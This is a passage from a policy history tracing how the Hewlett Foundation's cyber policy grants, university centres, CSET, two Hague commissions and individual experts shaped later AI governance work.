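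The initiative then grew because of a tax rule. That summer the Hewlett Foundation found that it had to give away more money by the end of the year to keep the tax on its earnings at 1 per cent. From this extra money, it gave $15 million each to Berkeley, MIT and Stanford. All three had strong researchers, and few other institutions could have used that much money well so quickly. According to the foundation's November 2014 announcement, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity would study possible futures, MIT would develop ways to measure security, and Stanford would work on trust and the governance of networks.

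The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative closed at the end of 2023. It cost $163.6 million, including 344 grants worth $157 million, according to the *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which the foundation commissioned from the consulting firm Informing Change. The foundation defined cyber policy to include internet governance, encryption and privacy as well as security. After 2017 it gave larger and longer grants to fewer think tanks, including the Carnegie Endowment and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

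### What the evaluations found

Early results were mixed. Camber Collective's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016) drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, about half of them grantees. The three university grants made up about 70 per cent of the money approved by then, but their results were "less clear" than those of some smaller grants and needed more time. One smaller grant, $380,000 to Harvard's Berkman Center, had already produced an influential report on encryption. Former officials told Camber they had almost no time to read outside papers and relied on people they trusted. If officials still work this way, experts who moved from cyber policy to AI may have influenced AI policy without being cited.

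Informing Change found that by 2023 there were more university programmes in cyber policy, more graduates and better-informed journalists. It concluded that the evidence strongly supported most grantees' view that the Hewlett Foundation had significantly affected the field. But much of that evidence came from interviews with the foundation's own staff, grantees and consultants, and none of the evaluators' methods could show how the field would have grown without the foundation's money. The evaluators also acknowledged that experts often advise governments informally or in confidence, which makes their contribution to policy hard to measure. Demand for graduates was still low, and it was unclear whether the think tanks could replace Hewlett's funding.

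In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation asked whether it had created the growing interest in cyber policy or benefited from it, and concluded that it had done both. This is plausible, since governments and companies would have paid more attention to cybersecurity after the major attacks of those years anyway. The same question applies to the experts and centres that later took up AI.

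### What the university centres did next

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley launched an AI Security Initiative in 2019. In 2022 it helped found the AI Policy Hub, which trained 18 graduate students in three annual groups, according to CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*.

Much of the money for this work came from funders concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* records a $25,000 gift in July 2021 for work on AI standards, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in that area. The Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley* (2023) lists $600,000 for the AI Policy Hub. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity AI Risk Management Frameworks* records a further $200,000 in 2024, and Open Philanthropy gave a companion grant of $713,000 to a separate Berkeley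 organisation for related work. These four grants total about $1.5 million, a tenth of Hewlett's original gift to Berkeley, but the centre also received other funding for AI.

Hewlett had therefore paid for an institution that AI funders could later use for specific projects. It also shared staff with them. foraus' profile *Jessica Cussins Newman* shows that Newman, who later led the centre's AI work, was a fellow there while also working on AI policy for the Future of Life Institute. Ideas about AI risk were at least as likely to enter Berkeley's cyber centre from outside as to spread from it.

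MIT's centre, by then called the Internet Policy Research Initiative, held an AI Policy Congress in January 2019. MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future* reports that the centre organised it alongside a two-day meeting of the OECD, which was drafting recommendations on AI. An MIT professor guided OECD officials in training a neural network. Four months later the OECD's members adopted AI principles that many governments have since used. MIT gave some of the drafters technical training and a place to meet, but this does not show that it influenced what they wrote. R. David Edelman, who directed one of the centre's projects, questioned whether "AI governance" was the right way to frame the subject, because all governance might soon involve AI. Mueller made a similar objection five years later.

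Stanford replaced its Cyber Initiative with a broader Cyber Policy Center, which Stanford Law School dates to 2019. The Dutch politician Marietje Schaake held appointments at both the new centre and the university's AI institute.

### CSET came from the AI side

CSET began with AI rather than moving to it from cyber policy, although Hewlett counted it among its main think tanks. Open Philanthropy provided $55 million to found it in January 2019. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI began.

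Hewlett's money came later and paid for work on both subjects. CSET (2019) announced a $2 million grant that November for CyberAI, a project on cybersecurity and AI. A renewal raised the total to $5 million over five years, according to CSET. The project studied whether automation would help defenders, how much it would increase the risk of accidental damage, and how attackers might deceive AI systems. Most of these questions were about AI's effects on cybersecurity. They overlapped with AI governance but did not cover most of it.

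### Two commissions in The Hague

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute, is the clearest institutional link between cyber diplomacy and AI diplomacy. With the Dutch foreign ministry's support, it has served as secretariat for both the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, whose main report is *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), and the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, whose main report is *Responsible by Design* (2025).

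| | Cyberspace commission | Military AI commission |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Munich Security Conference, 2017 | First REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 |
| Main backers | The Dutch, French and Singaporean governments, Microsoft, the Internet Society and Afilias, a domain name company | The Dutch foreign ministry; research institutes and the British government supported meetings or took part |
| Members | 28 commissioners from 16 countries, including former officials, internet engineers and company executives | A chair and 17 commissioners, including computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers, with 31 expert advisers |
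| Method | More than 20 commissioned studies, public consultations and hearings at other conferences | Meetings in five regions, and a "red teaming" exercise in which governments and others commented on a draft |
| Product | Eight norms | Three principles and five main recommendations |

The cyberspace commission wrote its norms to fill gaps in the UN's list of eleven. Several of them apply to companies and other private groups as well as states:

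1. Nobody should intentionally and substantially damage the "public core" of the internet.
2. Nobody should disrupt the technical systems that elections and referendums depend on.
3. Nobody should tamper with products during development or production if this could seriously destabilise cyberspace.
4. Nobody should take over the public's devices for botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines.
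5. States should have a transparent procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, and should normally disclose them.
6. Makers of important products should give priority to security and fix flaws promptly.
7. States should require basic security measures.
8. Private groups should not carry out offensive cyber operations, and states should stop those that do.

The public core includes the systems that everybody's connections depend on, such as the domain name system. Joseph Nye, one of the commissioners, defended the norm in *Eight norms for stability in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019), arguing that authoritarian and democratic governments could agree to leave these systems alone even while they disagreed about free speech. The same shared interest keeps the domain name system's single root from splitting. In 2021 the first UN Open-Ended Working Group called on states to help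 ensure the internet's general availability and integrity, in words very close to the commission's.

The military AI commission's central idea is "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start of development. It also wants a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts to advise governments. Its main recommendations include no equivalent of the public core. It had less reason to propose one, because AI has no shared root to protect.

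The two commissions also differ on binding law. Nye wrote that a cyber treaty would be impossible to verify and would soon be out of date. The military AI commission called for a legally binding commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which would be at least as hard to verify. The commission weakened this demand in its explanation by accepting national policy declarations as an alternative to an international agreement. UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed the proposal but said the real value of the commission's report would depend on the actions it inspired. Four months later, the summit at A Coruña left the proposal out.

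The Dutch government and the Hague institute evidently reused the format of an independent commission with members from several professions, a group of advisers and a final report for diplomats. This format passed from cyber to AI more clearly than the people or the norms did. The two reports list no commissioner or secretariat employee in common, and the military AI commission took some of its experts from AI research instead. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Matthijs Maas, who had co-written the 2020 paper on whether to centralise AI governance.

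### Six people who changed fields

Some individuals carried a specific idea or method with them. Others brought experience and contacts, whose effect is harder to trace:

| Person | Earlier work | Work on AI | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Schmitt | Directed the Tallinn Manual | Co-directs the Lieber Manual | The method of restating existing law |
| Wolfgang Kleinwächter | UN working group on internet governance; ICANN board; cyberspace commission | Statement to the UN's AI consultations in 2026 | The 2005 definition of internet governance |
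| Thomas Reinhold | A research paper for the cyberspace commission | Co-wrote the 2022 study that called AI and cyber weapons "natural siblings" | The difficulty of verifying limits on software |
| Ben Buchanan | Research on attribution and on conflict between states in cyberspace | Led CyberAI; advised the White House on AI | Concern about escalation and accidents |
| Marietje Schaake | European Parliament; cyberspace commission | Stanford; UN and EU bodies on AI | No specific idea documented |
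| Maria Ressa | Internet Governance Forum's leadership panel | Co-chairs the UN's AI panel | No specific idea documented |

Buchanan, who had written the article on attribution with Thomas Rid, moved gradually from cyber policy to AI. His first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), argues that governments break into one another's networks partly to defend themselves, but that the victim may mistake this for preparation for an attack. At CSET he asked how automation would affect the same danger. In a 2020 paper he then described modern AI as a product of algorithms, data and compute, and considered how governments could use each of them. This is one of his best-known ideas about AI, but it did not come from cyber policy, where compute had been much less important. He later served as the Biden administration's special adviser on AI.

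Schaake's career shows why it is hard to credit a result to one field. She left the European Parliament in 2019 and joined both the cyber centre and the AI institute at Stanford, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. A Freeman Spogli Institute profile also lists her as a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. In 2024 that body proposed the scientific panel and global dialogue that the UN created a year later, but it had 39 members, and its report does not record who suggested what. Schaake then chaired one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of her vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, came from GovAI.

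### Money, attention and influence

The AI programmes at Berkeley, MIT and Georgetown all began in 2019 or early 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and while Hewlett was still funding cyber policy. This suggests that cyber experts did not turn to AI only because it became famous. They already studied software, security and the companies that made both, so AI was a natural next subject.

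Early movers could still have followed money, because some was available by January 2017. That month a group of donors launched a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6M*. FinSMEs reported that Hewlett promised $1 million of this. Harvard's internet research centre, by then called the Berkman Klein Center, was one of the fund's two founding academic institutions. Internet scholars were therefore working on AI around the time Dafoe called for research on it at Oxford. The fund's first grants concentrated on media, criminal justice and self-driving cars, whereas Dafoe was more concerned with how states would handle very advanced AI.

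The group around Oxford and the AI laboratories worked on governing the most capable models before the university cyber centres did, and had more influence. Dafoe's research agenda and the 2018 report both appeared before the centres started their AI programmes. Researchers from the group later worked at leading AI companies, where they could put their proposals into practice. They learned from computer security, but mostly through the security specialists who wrote the 2018 report with them, and there is little sign that they needed the Hewlett centres to do so. This is consistent with Mok's remark that people in AI governance had never thought about internet governance.

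Veterans of internet and cyber policy have had more influence on military AI and at the UN. Governments already had forums, legal manuals and established ways of negotiating in those areas, and they needed people who knew how to use them. Schmitt had a tested method for writing a manual, and the Hague institute had experience running a commission. Companies deciding whether to release a model had less use for either.

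The Hewlett Foundation has followed the experts it once funded into AI. In 2026, three years after it left cyber policy, it announced a $100 million initiative on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). One of its exploratory grants gave the Hoover Institution at Stanford $2.5 million for a laboratory that will run exercises on unexpected technological change (Hoover Institution, 2026). Herbert Lin, a security scholar who earlier worked on cyber attribution, is one of the laboratory's two leaders.
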